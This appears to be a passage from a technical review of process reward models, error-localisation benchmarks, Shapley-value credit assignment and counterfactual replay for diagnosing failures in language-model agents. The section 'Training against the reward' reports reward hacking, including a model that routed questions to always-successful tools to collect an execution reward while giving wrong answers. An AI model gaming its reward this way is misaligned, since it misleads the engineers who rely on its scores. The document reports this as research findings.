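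Ding and colleagues based their remedy on this pattern. They train only on problems that the completer solves often enough, and they soften the labels of the two steps before the supposed error by setting each to ĉₜ divided by the completer's solve rate, capped at 1. If the capable completer solves the pens problem 75% of the time, the label of step 3 falls from 1 to (3/8) / 0.75 = 0.5, and the label of step 4 from 1 to 0.17. The reward model is then no longer trained to treat the faulty step as certainly correct.

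In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Monte Carlo labels from seven completers matched the human labels in PRM800K's test set for only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger completers were not reliably more accurate. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

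Xie and colleagues then used a second language model to read the successful continuations. A continuation that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step being labeled no longer counted as evidence that the step was right. This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, leaving about three in ten wrong. The filter can catch a repaired error because the repair appears in the text, but it can't help when a weak completer fails from a correct step, since a failed continuation doesn't show whether the step or the completer caused the failure. For those cases, Xie and colleagues trained the reward model in several rounds and replaced a label with the model's own score wherever the two differed sharply.

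### Testing reward models on human-marked errors

Noisy labels might still produce a good reward model if the noise averages out over a large training set. Testing this requires errors that people have located, which usually come from ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues built it from solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K and three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or labeled it error-free. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because the correctness of later steps is debatable, as with the calculator's 96 in the pens pipeline.

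For ProcessBench, three experts examined each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts gave the same answer, and about 30% of solutions were dropped during annotation. This makes the labels more reliable, but it presumably also removes many of the solutions whose first error is hardest to locate. ProcessBench scores therefore probably overstate how well a method would do on ordinary failures.

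The benchmark also has 521 solutions that reach the right final answer despite an error, out of 2,221 solutions with an error, so nearly a quarter of the marked errors are not faults. Among solutions with a right answer, errors are most common on the hardest problems. They appear in 51.8% of these solutions in Omni-MATH, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

The main score is called F1, but it isn't the usual combination of precision and recall. If a method finds the exact first error in a share a of the faulty solutions and passes a share b of the error-free ones,

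F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A method that never finds an error has a = 0 and so an F1 of 0, however many correct solutions it passes. Xie and colleagues report that on Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd finds the first error in 14.2% of the faulty solutions and passes 73.0% of the error-free ones, for an F1 of 23.8. An engineer who already knows that a solution failed needs only the localisation accuracy, 14.2%.

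In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models generally did worse than prompted critics, which are general language models instructed to check a solution step by step. The reward models also did worse than a simple one that the team trained on PRM800K. Newer models have changed the ranking considerably. The table gives average F1 over the four problem sets.

| Model | Training labels | F1 |
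|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 31.5 |
| PRM800K model from Zheng and colleagues | Human | 56.5 |
| Xie and colleagues' model | Filtered and refined Monte Carlo | 57.4 |
| SCAN | Softened Monte Carlo | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Right or wrong final answer | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 61.9 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | None | 79.3 |
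| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

Cleaner labels help. Xie and colleagues' model scored 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after they filtered out the repaired errors, and 57.4 after the extra rounds of training. Ding and colleagues report a similar rise, from 19.9 to 59.1. Neither result matches GPT-4o, the prompted critic from the original comparison.

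Small gaps in the table mean little because its figures come from several papers that don't always agree. Xie and colleagues report an average of 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2, an earlier reward model, while *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6. Models of this kind output raw scores, so different thresholds may explain the difference.

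### A small trained model overtakes most critics

Fan and colleagues also built TIPS, the highest-scoring trained model in the table. It reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final answer is right. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels aren't rewarded directly, but they improve because checking the steps is a good way to predict the outcome. About 3,200 solutions with known outcomes were enough to train it.

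A lower bound sets out when this should work:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is in the model's initial reading R. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that initial reading. The second depends on Pₑ, how often the model predicts the outcome wrongly. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if we knew which steps were valid. The reasoning must therefore contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess from the initial reading, the model learns to predict it well, and the steps largely determine it.

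Fan and colleagues argue that the last condition naturally holds in mathematics. ProcessBench suggests that it holds less well on hard problems, since more than half of the correct answers in Omni-MATH come with a faulty step. TIPS still scores 80.0 there, compared with 89.5 on GSM8K. The bound gives only a minimum, so this score doesn't contradict it, but the bound can't fully explain the score.

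Process reward models no longer trail prompted critics as a general rule. TIPS beats both of the newer prompted models in the table by almost 6 points. The gain is larger in a fairer comparison, which uses the same model with and without training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scores 60.3 as a prompted critic and 85.2 after TIPS training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports gains of 8 to 14 F1 points over a prompted judge, without any step labels.

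One reason not to overstate the reversal is that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, still scores higher than TIPS. *GPRM* (2026) lists the same F1 scores for o1-mini on all four problem sets and gives the two parts of each score. Prompted o1-mini finds the exact first error in 88.9% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 74.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. Oddly, it beats two much newer models by more than 8 points. Judging by its name, GPT-5.4-Instruct may not have reasoned at length before answering. A current reasoning model might well beat TIPS.

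The other reason is that TIPS writes an argument and then gives a verdict on each step, so it resembles a prompted critic with extra training more than the number-scoring reward models at the start of this comparison. Of the number-scoring models that Fan and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores highest, and its 78.3 is about level with the newer prompted critics. It relied partly on labels from a stronger model. The evidence that training helps a model find errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that a numerical score is the best way to report them.

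Researchers also disagree about whether step labels are still necessary. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes from its ProcessBench results that they remain particularly important for locating errors. TIPS, which appeared in the same month, beat every trained model in its comparison without using step labels. This may be partly because TIPS starts from a model that can already reason about a solution. Two older methods that also learn only from final answers scored 28.6 and 26.7 when Fan and colleagues trained them on the same 3,200 solutions.

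### Agents that use tools

Locating errors is harder when an agent searches the web or runs commands, because a step can be reasonable and still achieve nothing. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, and experts labelled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as a request for a valid web page that happens to be unavailable. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

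Under this rule, a judge can get most of the labels right and still misplace the first error. Suppose a ten-step run goes wrong at step 3 and never recovers, so steps 3 to 10 are all labelled −1. A judge that gives +1 to the first four steps and −1 to the rest agrees with eight of the ten labels but places the first error at step 5, two steps late.

Fan and colleagues therefore report first-error accuracy as well as step accuracy. They tested 20 language models as judges. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking did best on both measures, with 81.6% step accuracy but only 65.8% first-error accuracy. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. The judges gave +1 too often, and they often confused neutral steps with correct ones.

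The 65.8% includes error-free runs in which the judge correctly reported no error, so even this figure doesn't measure how accurately judges locate errors in runs that have them. A judge that never reported an error would still get credit for every error-free run. In HotPotQA and GAIA, two of the four task sources, a large share of first errors occur at step 1, so always blaming step 1 would be a useful baseline.

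The labels look reasonably sound. Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767), then settled their differences by discussion. However, they could see labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without seeing the model labels, and its labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. They take this to mean that the model labels mostly made the work easier. That seems fair, though the 5-point gap between the two agreement rates could reflect a small influence on the experts.

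All 20 judges were prompted language models, so their scores show how hard the task is but not whether a trained reward model would do better. TIPS provides some evidence that training helps, raising the first-error accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 43.7% to 49.1%. This is a much smaller gain than the 25 F1 points on ProcessBench. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the bound suggests why training on outcomes might help less here. Whether an agent's steps are correct is often a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. In BFCL, another of the four sources of tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs are correct, while in HotPotQA 14.0% of the steps in successful runs are wrong.

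## The case against: a reward measures contribution, not fault

Even a reward model that scored every output correctly might fail to locate a fault. The contribution reward measures how much worse the whole output gets when one module's part is missing. A faulty module can still improve the output, and a module that works perfectly can add nothing to it, so a module's contribution may not show whether it is faulty, even in very small systems.

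### Four small cases

Suppose a system has two modules, A and B, and a reward model gives 0.9 to a correct answer, 0.3 to a wrong one and 0.1 to an output with no usable answer. The table lists the reward for each combination of modules, followed by each module's contribution reward.

| Case | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
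| (a) The answer needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (b) A and B do the same work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) The answer needs both, and A is faulty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (d) Both are faulty, and either fault spoils the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Case (a) is the earlier example, in which the contributions add up to 1.6 and the full reward is 0.9. This breaks the bound that Gao and colleagues state, as does case (c), in which the contributions add up to 0.4 and the full reward is 0.3. Case (a) is the least harmful of the four for diagnosis, because neither module is at fault or appears to be.

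In case (b), A and B might be two retrievers that fetch the same correct fact. Each contributes 0 because the other also supplies the fact. If a third module then caused a failure, a rule that assigns fault to the module with the lowest contribution could pick one of the two working retrievers.

Case (c) is more serious. Let A be the parser that drops the 30 returned pens and B the calculator that correctly works out 12 × 8. Without the parser there is no answer, so the faulty parser gets +0.2, the same as the faultless calculator. Comparing each module with its usual contribution doesn't distinguish them either. On questions the system answers correctly, both modules contribute 0.8, as in case (a), so both drop by 0.6 on this failure.

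In case (d), the two retrievers each supply a different false fact, and either one alone makes the answer wrong. Removing one leaves the other, so the reward stays at 0.3 and both contributions are 0. The two retrievers are both at fault, but they get the same scores as the two working duplicates in case (b).

### What the Shapley value repairs

The standard remedy for the first two cases is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. It averages a module's contribution over every order in which the modules could join the system. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of language-model agents. For a system of n modules, the value of module i is

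φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of modules that leaves out i, and v(S) is the performance with only the modules in S active. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two modules can join in only two orders. In case (a), A adds nothing if it joins first (0.1 stays at 0.1) and 0.8 if it joins second (0.1 rises to 0.9). Its average is 0.4, and so is B's. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the full system and no system. In case (b), A adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its average is again 0.4. The Shapley value removes the double counting in (a) and restores the missing credit in (b).

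Several recent papers make one or more of these points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. When each step's effect is measured separately, the two effects add up to about 2 if the other step is kept wrong and about 0 if it is resampled, while the Shapley value gives each step half. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that deletion scores fall to zero when every agent has a clone, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that identical solution attempts receive equal Shapley shares. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide a system's reward, claims instead that an agent duplicating another's work gets almost no credit. This is true only when the other agent has already joined. The Shapley value averages over both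 orders, so the duplicate in case (b) gets half.

In case (c), the faulty parser, A, adds nothing if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so it gets 0.1, and so does the calculator. In case (d), each module adds 0.2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which again gives 0.1 each. The Shapley value can't distinguish the system with one faulty module from the system with two, and it gives every module positive credit. It divides up the value of the output that the system produced, without comparing that output with the right one. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to measure how important each agent is and a separate counterfactual analysis to identify the culprit.

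Shapley values also require many more scores. With nine modules, as in DeCoRL, there are 512 subsets to score, while deleting modules one at a time takes only ten scores. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore approximates an agent's Shapley value by the reward with the agent minus the reward without it, which brings back the problems of cases (a) and (b). It also sets the planning agent's credit to the average of the worker agents' credits, after raising any negative ones to zero. The planner's credit can then never be negative, however bad its plan was, which may be fine for training but rules out blaming the planner.

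### Deletion scores and Shapley values on a real agent

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers commonly add to an agent, so we can compare the two kinds of score on a real system. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B and answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. With all five components, it scored 0.210 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The contributions below are calculated from Liu's scores.

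| Component | Score without it | Contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.027 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.142 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.210 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | 0.254 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | 0.213 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Both methods rank tool use first, but deletion ranks memory last and the Shapley value ranks planning last. The evidence against memory is also weak. When Liu repeated some of the configurations with ten random seeds, the full agent averaged 0.177 and the agent without memory averaged 0.170, so memory no longer appeared to do harm. A contribution is the difference between two noisy scores, so an engineer who computes it from one run may be measuring mostly noise.

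The large value for tool use illustrates case (c). As Liu acknowledges, the tool-use component also contains the command that submits the final answer, so an agent without it can hardly score. Even a badly written tool component would therefore look valuable on this test.

Averages over 100 questions also don't identify which component caused a single failure. Liu examined 19 questions on which tool use alone succeeded but the full agent failed. Planning disrupted 84% of them, memory and reflection 68% each, and structured reasoning 58%. The harmful component varied by question, and there was often more than one.

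### Replacing an output instead of deleting it

In case (c), replacing the parser's faulty output with the correct list of quantities raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.9. In a chain like the pens pipeline, the calculator also has to run again on the corrected list. Replacing the calculator's output with a correct one changes nothing, because it had already computed 12 × 8 correctly. Deletion scored the parser's fault as +0.2, whereas replacement measures it as a shortfall of 0.6.

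A fault is a difference between what a module produced and what it should have produced, so the relevant test is replacement, which compares the module's output with a correct one. Deletion only compares it with no output.

Replacing one output at a time still fails in case (d). Correcting A's false fact leaves the reward at 0.3 because B's false fact still makes the answer wrong. Applying the Shapley value to corrections solves this. The reward is 0.3 if neither module or only one is corrected, and 0.9 if both are, so each correction is worth 0.3 on average and both faults are identified. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) does something similar for faulty messages that reach financial agents. When two faults are each sufficient to cause a loss, it splits the blame evenly instead of choosing one.

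Yang and colleagues also replace modules instead of deleting them. They start with an agent whose planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules all run on Llama3-8B, then swap in another model's modules in all 16 combinations. On a flight-booking task, moving all four modules to the larger Llama3-70B cut accuracy from 19.94% to 1.59%. The Shapley values attribute almost all of the loss to the action module (−0.275), while the reasoning module helped (+0.089). If the action module had been deleted instead, the agent couldn't have acted, and an engineer would have learned very little.

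The result depends on the replacement, however, and theirs is only another model's module, not a correct output. When Yang and colleagues changed the default model to GPT-3.5-turbo on a robot task, they checked whether pairs of models kept the same order. For the reasoning module 91.67% of pairs did, but for reflection only 58.33%, not far above the 50% expected from chance. (They give an overall figure of 85.18%, but the average over the four modules is 77%.)

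### When the reward model itself is wrong

So far the reward model has reliably given 0.9 to right answers and 0.3 to wrong ones. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changes the scores of leading reward models, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changes them a lot. They conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. "12 × 8 = 96, so 96 pens remain" is coherent, and its only error is that it ignores part of the question. A reward model that barely uses the question is poorly equipped to detect that error.

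Xu and colleagues also found that scores vary a lot when a solution is truncated or has incomplete steps. This is especially a problem for contribution rewards, because deleting a module's part leaves the output incomplete. Some of the drop in reward may reflect the gap in the text rather than the value of the deleted part. They didn't test DeCoRL, so the size of this effect in DeCoRL is unknown.

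*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and attributes this partly to their training data. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so correct labels outnumber incorrect ones. A model with this bias will tend to miss a fault or place it at a later step, where the error has become obvious.

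A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had 19 language models choose the better of two responses and list their reasons, then measured what share of a human expert's reasons each list contained. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose about equally well, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower. In one example, where the task was to write advertisements within a limit of 100 characters, both models chose the response that the expert preferred. To justify the choice, o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini relied on the response's own statement that it was under 100 characters and praised its emoji.

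Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. That figure slightly understates their performance, since some experts gave seven reasons and the models could list only five, and a reason the expert left out isn't necessarily a bad one. But the gap between the two OpenAI models matters for diagnosis because, if a judge's score depends on emoji and labels, removing the module that supplies them will lower the reward more than removing a wrong calculation will. Training on correct choices alone made the reasons worse, but when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons as well, the share matched rose from 25% to 37%.

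*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests how well such judges find bad actions by agents that operate a computer. It counts an action as correct if it raises the chance that the task will succeed, so the labels themselves measure contribution. Some of the bad actions come from runs that succeeded. Of the 346 labelled actions, 164 are bad, so a judge that called every action bad would be right 47% of the time. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5V-106B, the strongest of the seven models tested, with two prompts, and for a group of three judges that gives a verdict only when they all agree.

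| Judge | Precision when it marks an action as bad | Share of bad actions found |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, shown the run up to the action | 78.5% | 44.5% |
| GLM-4.5V, shown the whole run | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Three judges in agreement | 85.1% | 24.4% |

No version is both reliable and thorough. Together, the three judges are usually right when they flag an action, but they miss three-quarters of the bad ones. The test is harder than ordinary debugging because the annotators deliberately picked bad actions that look reasonable, but those are the ones an engineer would most want help with.

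### Training against the reward

These errors get worse when developers train modules on the same scores, because training then favours outputs that the reward model overrates. This is known as reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible-looking steps, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that its method makes reward hacking rarer and milder but doesn't eliminate it.

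A reward model may be least able to find faults in modules that were trained to maximize its scores, and DeCoRL uses the same reward model for training and diagnosis. Gao and colleagues write that training the modules in phases is important for preventing reward hacking, but their evidence is that joint training lowers benchmark scores, which could have other causes.

Reward hacking doesn't require a faulty reward model. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by calling software tools, with a reward computed entirely by programs. Its four parts check that the output is well formed, the calls match the tools' specifications (the parsing reward), the calls run without error (the execution reward) and the final answer is right. They then retrained the model with parts of the reward left out.

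| Reward | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, questions needing one call |
|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15% | 94.38% |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.58% | 87.29% |
| Format, answer and parsing | 71.28% | 95.21% |
| All four parts | 98.57% | 99.38% |

Adding the execution reward without the parsing reward made the model worse. The overall drop of 2.6 points could be chance, but the drop of 7 points on one-call questions is harder to dismiss. According to the training logs, the model had learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that nearly always run, which would explain the drop. It collected the execution reward while giving wrong answers. An engineer who looked only at the execution score would have wrongly ruled out the tool calls as the source of the fault.

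The same table contains a real example of case (a), though it involves parts of a reward rather than modules. Removing only the execution reward from the full version lowers the score by 27.3 points, and removing only the parsing reward lowers it by 35.0. These drops add up to 62.3 points, but removing both rewards lowers the score by only 32.4.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of reward-based attribution can reasonably point out that DeCoRL also uses a local reward, which scores each module's output against the problem and in principle handles the cases where contributions fail. It would be low for the faulty parser and high for the calculator in case (c), high for both duplicates in (b), and low for both faulty retrievers in (d). But when DeCoRL was tested without the contribution reward, localisation accuracy fell below the baseline, so the local reward did poorly on its own. The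 local reward also has to compare an output with the question, which is where Xu and colleagues found reward models weakest.

A second reply is to replace learned scores with checks that a program can run. *CUARewardBench* suggests combining the two, and gives the example of an agent that must compress an image to under 600 KB. A screenshot doesn't show the file size, but a script can read it. In the pens example, a program could compare the numbers in the question with the parser's list and find that 30 is missing, though it would raise false alarms on questions that contain irrelevant numbers. Where such checks exist, they are better evidence than a reward model's score, but they don't cover every fault. In the reward that Kulkarni and colleagues designed, a well-formed call to the wrong tool can pass every check except the one on the final answer, and that check doesn't identify the call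 responsible.

The most modest reply is that debugging needs only a ranking of suspects. An engineer who can inspect modules one by one saves time if the faulty one is usually near the top. Xu and colleagues give this some support by suggesting that current reward models may be better at ranking than at verifying, although they mean ranking whole responses, not the modules behind one response. But a ranking by contribution can still be systematically wrong, because the more essential a module is, the further down the list its faults tend to appear. The ranking does well in case (d), where both faulty modules score 0 and come first. In case (c), however, the faulty parser scores +0.2, so the engineer would first have to inspect every module that had nothing to add to the question, such as one that checks style.

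## The case for rerunning the system with one part changed

An alternative to scoring components is to correct one component's output, rerun the rest of the system and see whether the failure disappears. On this view, a component is at fault if correcting its output would have prevented the failure. The method needs a reward only to score the final answer after the change. For the pens question, a program can do this by comparing the new answer with 66. Because the change replaces the parser's output instead of deleting it, the parser's positive contribution no longer hides its fault.

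### Counterfactual replay

Researchers call this method counterfactual replay. It starts from a failed run in which the system has recorded every component's output, and works as follows:

1. Replace the first component's output with a corrected one.
2. Run every later component again on the new output.
3. Score the new final answer. If it is right, blame this component and stop.
4. Otherwise, restore the original output and repeat with the next component.

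Write τ for the run, Ω(τ) for its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and R(τ, t, a′) for the run that results from replacing the output of component t with a′ and rerunning the rest. Replay looks for

t* = the smallest t for which Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1.

In the pens pipeline, the search stops at the first row of this table. The other rows show what it would find if it continued.

| Component | Corrected output | Final answer | Reward |
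|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 12 boxes, 8 pens each, 30 returned | 66 | 1 |
| Retriever | No change needed | 96 | 0 |
| Calculator | No change needed (12 × 8 is 96) | 96 | 0 |
| Integrator | No change needed (it reports the number it receives) | 96 | 0 |

The result is unambiguous only because the later modules never see the question. If the integrator could read it, a corrected integrator could also subtract the 30 pens and produce 66. Correcting either module would then repair the failure, and blaming the earlier one would be a convention. An engineer might reasonably prefer to fix the integrator if that would also catch other modules' mistakes.

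Choosing the earliest successful correction can even lead us to blame a component that did nothing wrong. In the five-step pens solution, the mistake was the claim in step 3 that the returned pens were never among the 96. If someone replaced step 2, which was correct, with "12 × 8 = 96 pens, and we still have to subtract the 30 returned ones," the model would probably go on to reach 66, and we would wrongly blame step 2. To prevent this, whoever writes the corrections has to judge every step before the rerun and leave the correct ones unchanged.

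Replay can also fail to find any fault, as in the earlier case of two retrievers, where either one's false facts were enough to spoil the answer. An engineer would have to correct both together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of components.

### Labels made by replay

People can write the corrections for a few failures, but not for thousands. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, gave the job to a language model, DeepSeek-R1. It sees the whole failed run, any error messages from tools, and the correct solution. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction, and the system reruns everything after it. The first step whose correction rescues the run becomes the label, together with the agent that took it. (Their printed formula has success and failure the wrong way round, but their algorithm has them right.)

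If the model is shown the correct solution, it could leak the answer into its correction. In the pens example, it might correct the parser's list to "12 boxes of 8 pens, 30 returned, 66 left". The rerun would then succeed whether or not the original list was wrong. Because the search begins with the first step, such leaks would bias the labels toward early steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues want corrections that fix the local error without revealing the complete solution, but their algorithm doesn't check for leaks.

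They also planted faults by having DeepSeek-R1 corrupt a randomly chosen step in successful runs, then rerunning the rest. If the run now failed, they used the corrupted step as the label. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They did not label failures that no single correction could fix, so the dataset probably contains few cases like the two retrievers.

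The team then used these labels to train AgenTracer-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B that reads a failed run and names an agent and a step. Its reward is

R = format × (0.5 × step reward + 0.5 × agent reward).

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The agent reward is 1 for the right agent and 0 for a wrong one. The step reward depends on the distance d between the predicted step and the labelled one:

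step reward = exp(−d² / 2).

The step score is 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a miss by one step and 0.14 for a miss by two. A diagnosis that names the right agent but misses by one step therefore scores 0.80 overall. Unlike DeCoRL's rewards, which score the component, this reward scores the diagnosis.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on Who&When, the human-labelled failure logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected. The table gives accuracy when the models did not see the correct answer to the task.

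| Model | Longer logs, agent | Longer logs, step | Shorter logs, agent | Shorter logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 39.50% | 3.45% | 60.32% | 5.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.44% | 6.90% | 65.08% | 29.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.00% | 18.97% | 51.11% | 38.83% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.82% | 20.68% | 63.73% | 37.30% |

Training on the replayed and planted faults greatly improved step accuracy. Since people labeled the benchmark, this is good evidence that the training labels contain real information about where faults lie. The training set mixed the two kinds of fault, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

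AgenTracer-8B did not beat the larger models on every measure, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that it consistently surpasses them. On the shorter logs, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right agent slightly more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step slightly more often. On the longer logs, AgenTracer-8B's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in finding the right step is probably a single log, because most of the step scores are multiples of 1/58. In 2026 tests by Zheng and colleagues, a newer general model, Claude Opus 5, found the right step more often than any model in the table, although those tests seem to have used a smaller set of longer logs.

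AgenTracer-8B had a much larger lead on test cases held out from its own dataset. It found the right step in 57.63% of the mathematics failures, compared with 46.03% for Claude Sonnet 4. But DeepSeek-R1 helped make both the training labels and these test labels, so part of the lead may come from learning DeepSeek-R1's labeling patterns.

The most practical test didn't need labels. After each failure, the team gave the failing system AgenTracer-8B's written analysis and let it try again, for three rounds. Performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%, while CRITIC, an older self-correction method running on GPT-4.1, made one of the systems worse on general tasks. This shows that the analysis is useful, but perhaps not because it identifies the right step. A long analysis may contain good advice even if it identifies the wrong agent. Giving the systems similar advice about a randomly chosen step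 would help show whether identifying the right one matters.

### Planted faults that reach the answer and faults that don't

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, directly tested replay on agents that answer questions through several rounds of searching, called hops. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer, planted a fault at a known hop, and let the agent redo the remaining hops. In one set of experiments, they changed a single fact in the documents the agent had found.

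Many of these faults did no harm because the agent found the right information later. Of 527 changed facts, 350 still led to a correct answer. The agent recovered from 71% of faults at hop 1, 70% at hop 2 and 27% at hop 3. Pothuru and colleagues rightly excluded the recovered runs when they measured localisation, because those runs contain no failure to explain.

In the remaining 177 runs, only 60 of the wrong answers contained any of the changed text. The other 117 were wrong in some other way, so searching the final answers for the planted false fact would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

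The team compared four ways of finding the planted hop. A word-matching rule selects the earliest hop whose documents contain too little of the correct answer. A language-model judge reads the finished run. Frozen-hop repair redoes one search, keeps every other hop unchanged and generates a new answer. Suffix regeneration also redoes one search, but then has the agent redo all the later hops. This is the counterfactual replay described in the pens example. All four methods had access to the correct answer. The table shows the share of failures in which each method identified the exact hop, with 95% intervals in brackets.

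| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51) | Fault at hop 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 43% (33–53) | 49% (35–63) | 57% (41–73) |
| Frozen-hop repair | 88% (80–95) | 59% (45–72) | Not tested |
| Suffix regeneration | 92% (86–97) | 14% (4–24) | Not tested |

The word-matching rule picks hop 1 as the faulty hop every time, because an early hop rarely contains the final answer. Its perfect score in the first column is therefore no evidence that it can locate faults, and is a reason for caution about the other high scores there. Both repair methods try hop 1 first and stop at the first repair that works, which also favours hop 1. They were allowed only two attempts, so they never reached hop 3.

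The 14% for suffix regeneration is a serious problem for replay. A likely explanation is that the planted error exists only in the recorded run, while the documents are still correct. When the method redoes hop 1, it discards the corrupted hop 2 and the agent searches again. The agent then finds the right fact and answers correctly, so the method attributes the error to hop 1. Replaying from an early step reruns every later step too, so it doesn't test the early step alone.

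One example fits this explanation. The question was about the president of a country that had set up a commission with Indonesia. The agent correctly identified the country as East Timor at hop 2, and the experimenters replaced that answer with "Chris Harrison". The agent then reported that it couldn't find the president's name. Frozen-hop repair correctly located the fault at hop 2. Suffix regeneration placed it at hop 1, and the judge placed it at hop 3, where the agent had failed to find the name.

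Frozen-hop repair avoids this problem but has the opposite one. If later hops already depend on the fault, repairing its source while keeping those hops may not change the answer. It also wasn't clearly better than the judge. For faults at hop 2, it was right in 30 of 51 cases and the judge in 25, a difference that Pothuru and colleagues found could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

Cruder faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results, were harder to locate. On three-hop questions, the judge and frozen-hop repair each found 25% of these faults at hop 2, no better than picking one of the three hops at random. At hop 3, the judge found 43% and frozen-hop repair found 48%, but with 21 failures the intervals run from about 20% to over 70%. Different questions survived at each hop, so these figures don't show how accuracy changes with depth for the same question.

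### Chance and cost

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the change. Pothuru and colleagues ran their agents at the default level of randomness and did not report a control that reran the later hops without a planted fault. This matters because most planted faults didn't cause a failure. In the experiment with cruder faults, 43 of the 240 runs with a fault at hop 1 failed. If 10% of reruns would have failed anyway, about 24 of those 43 failures would have happened without the fault.

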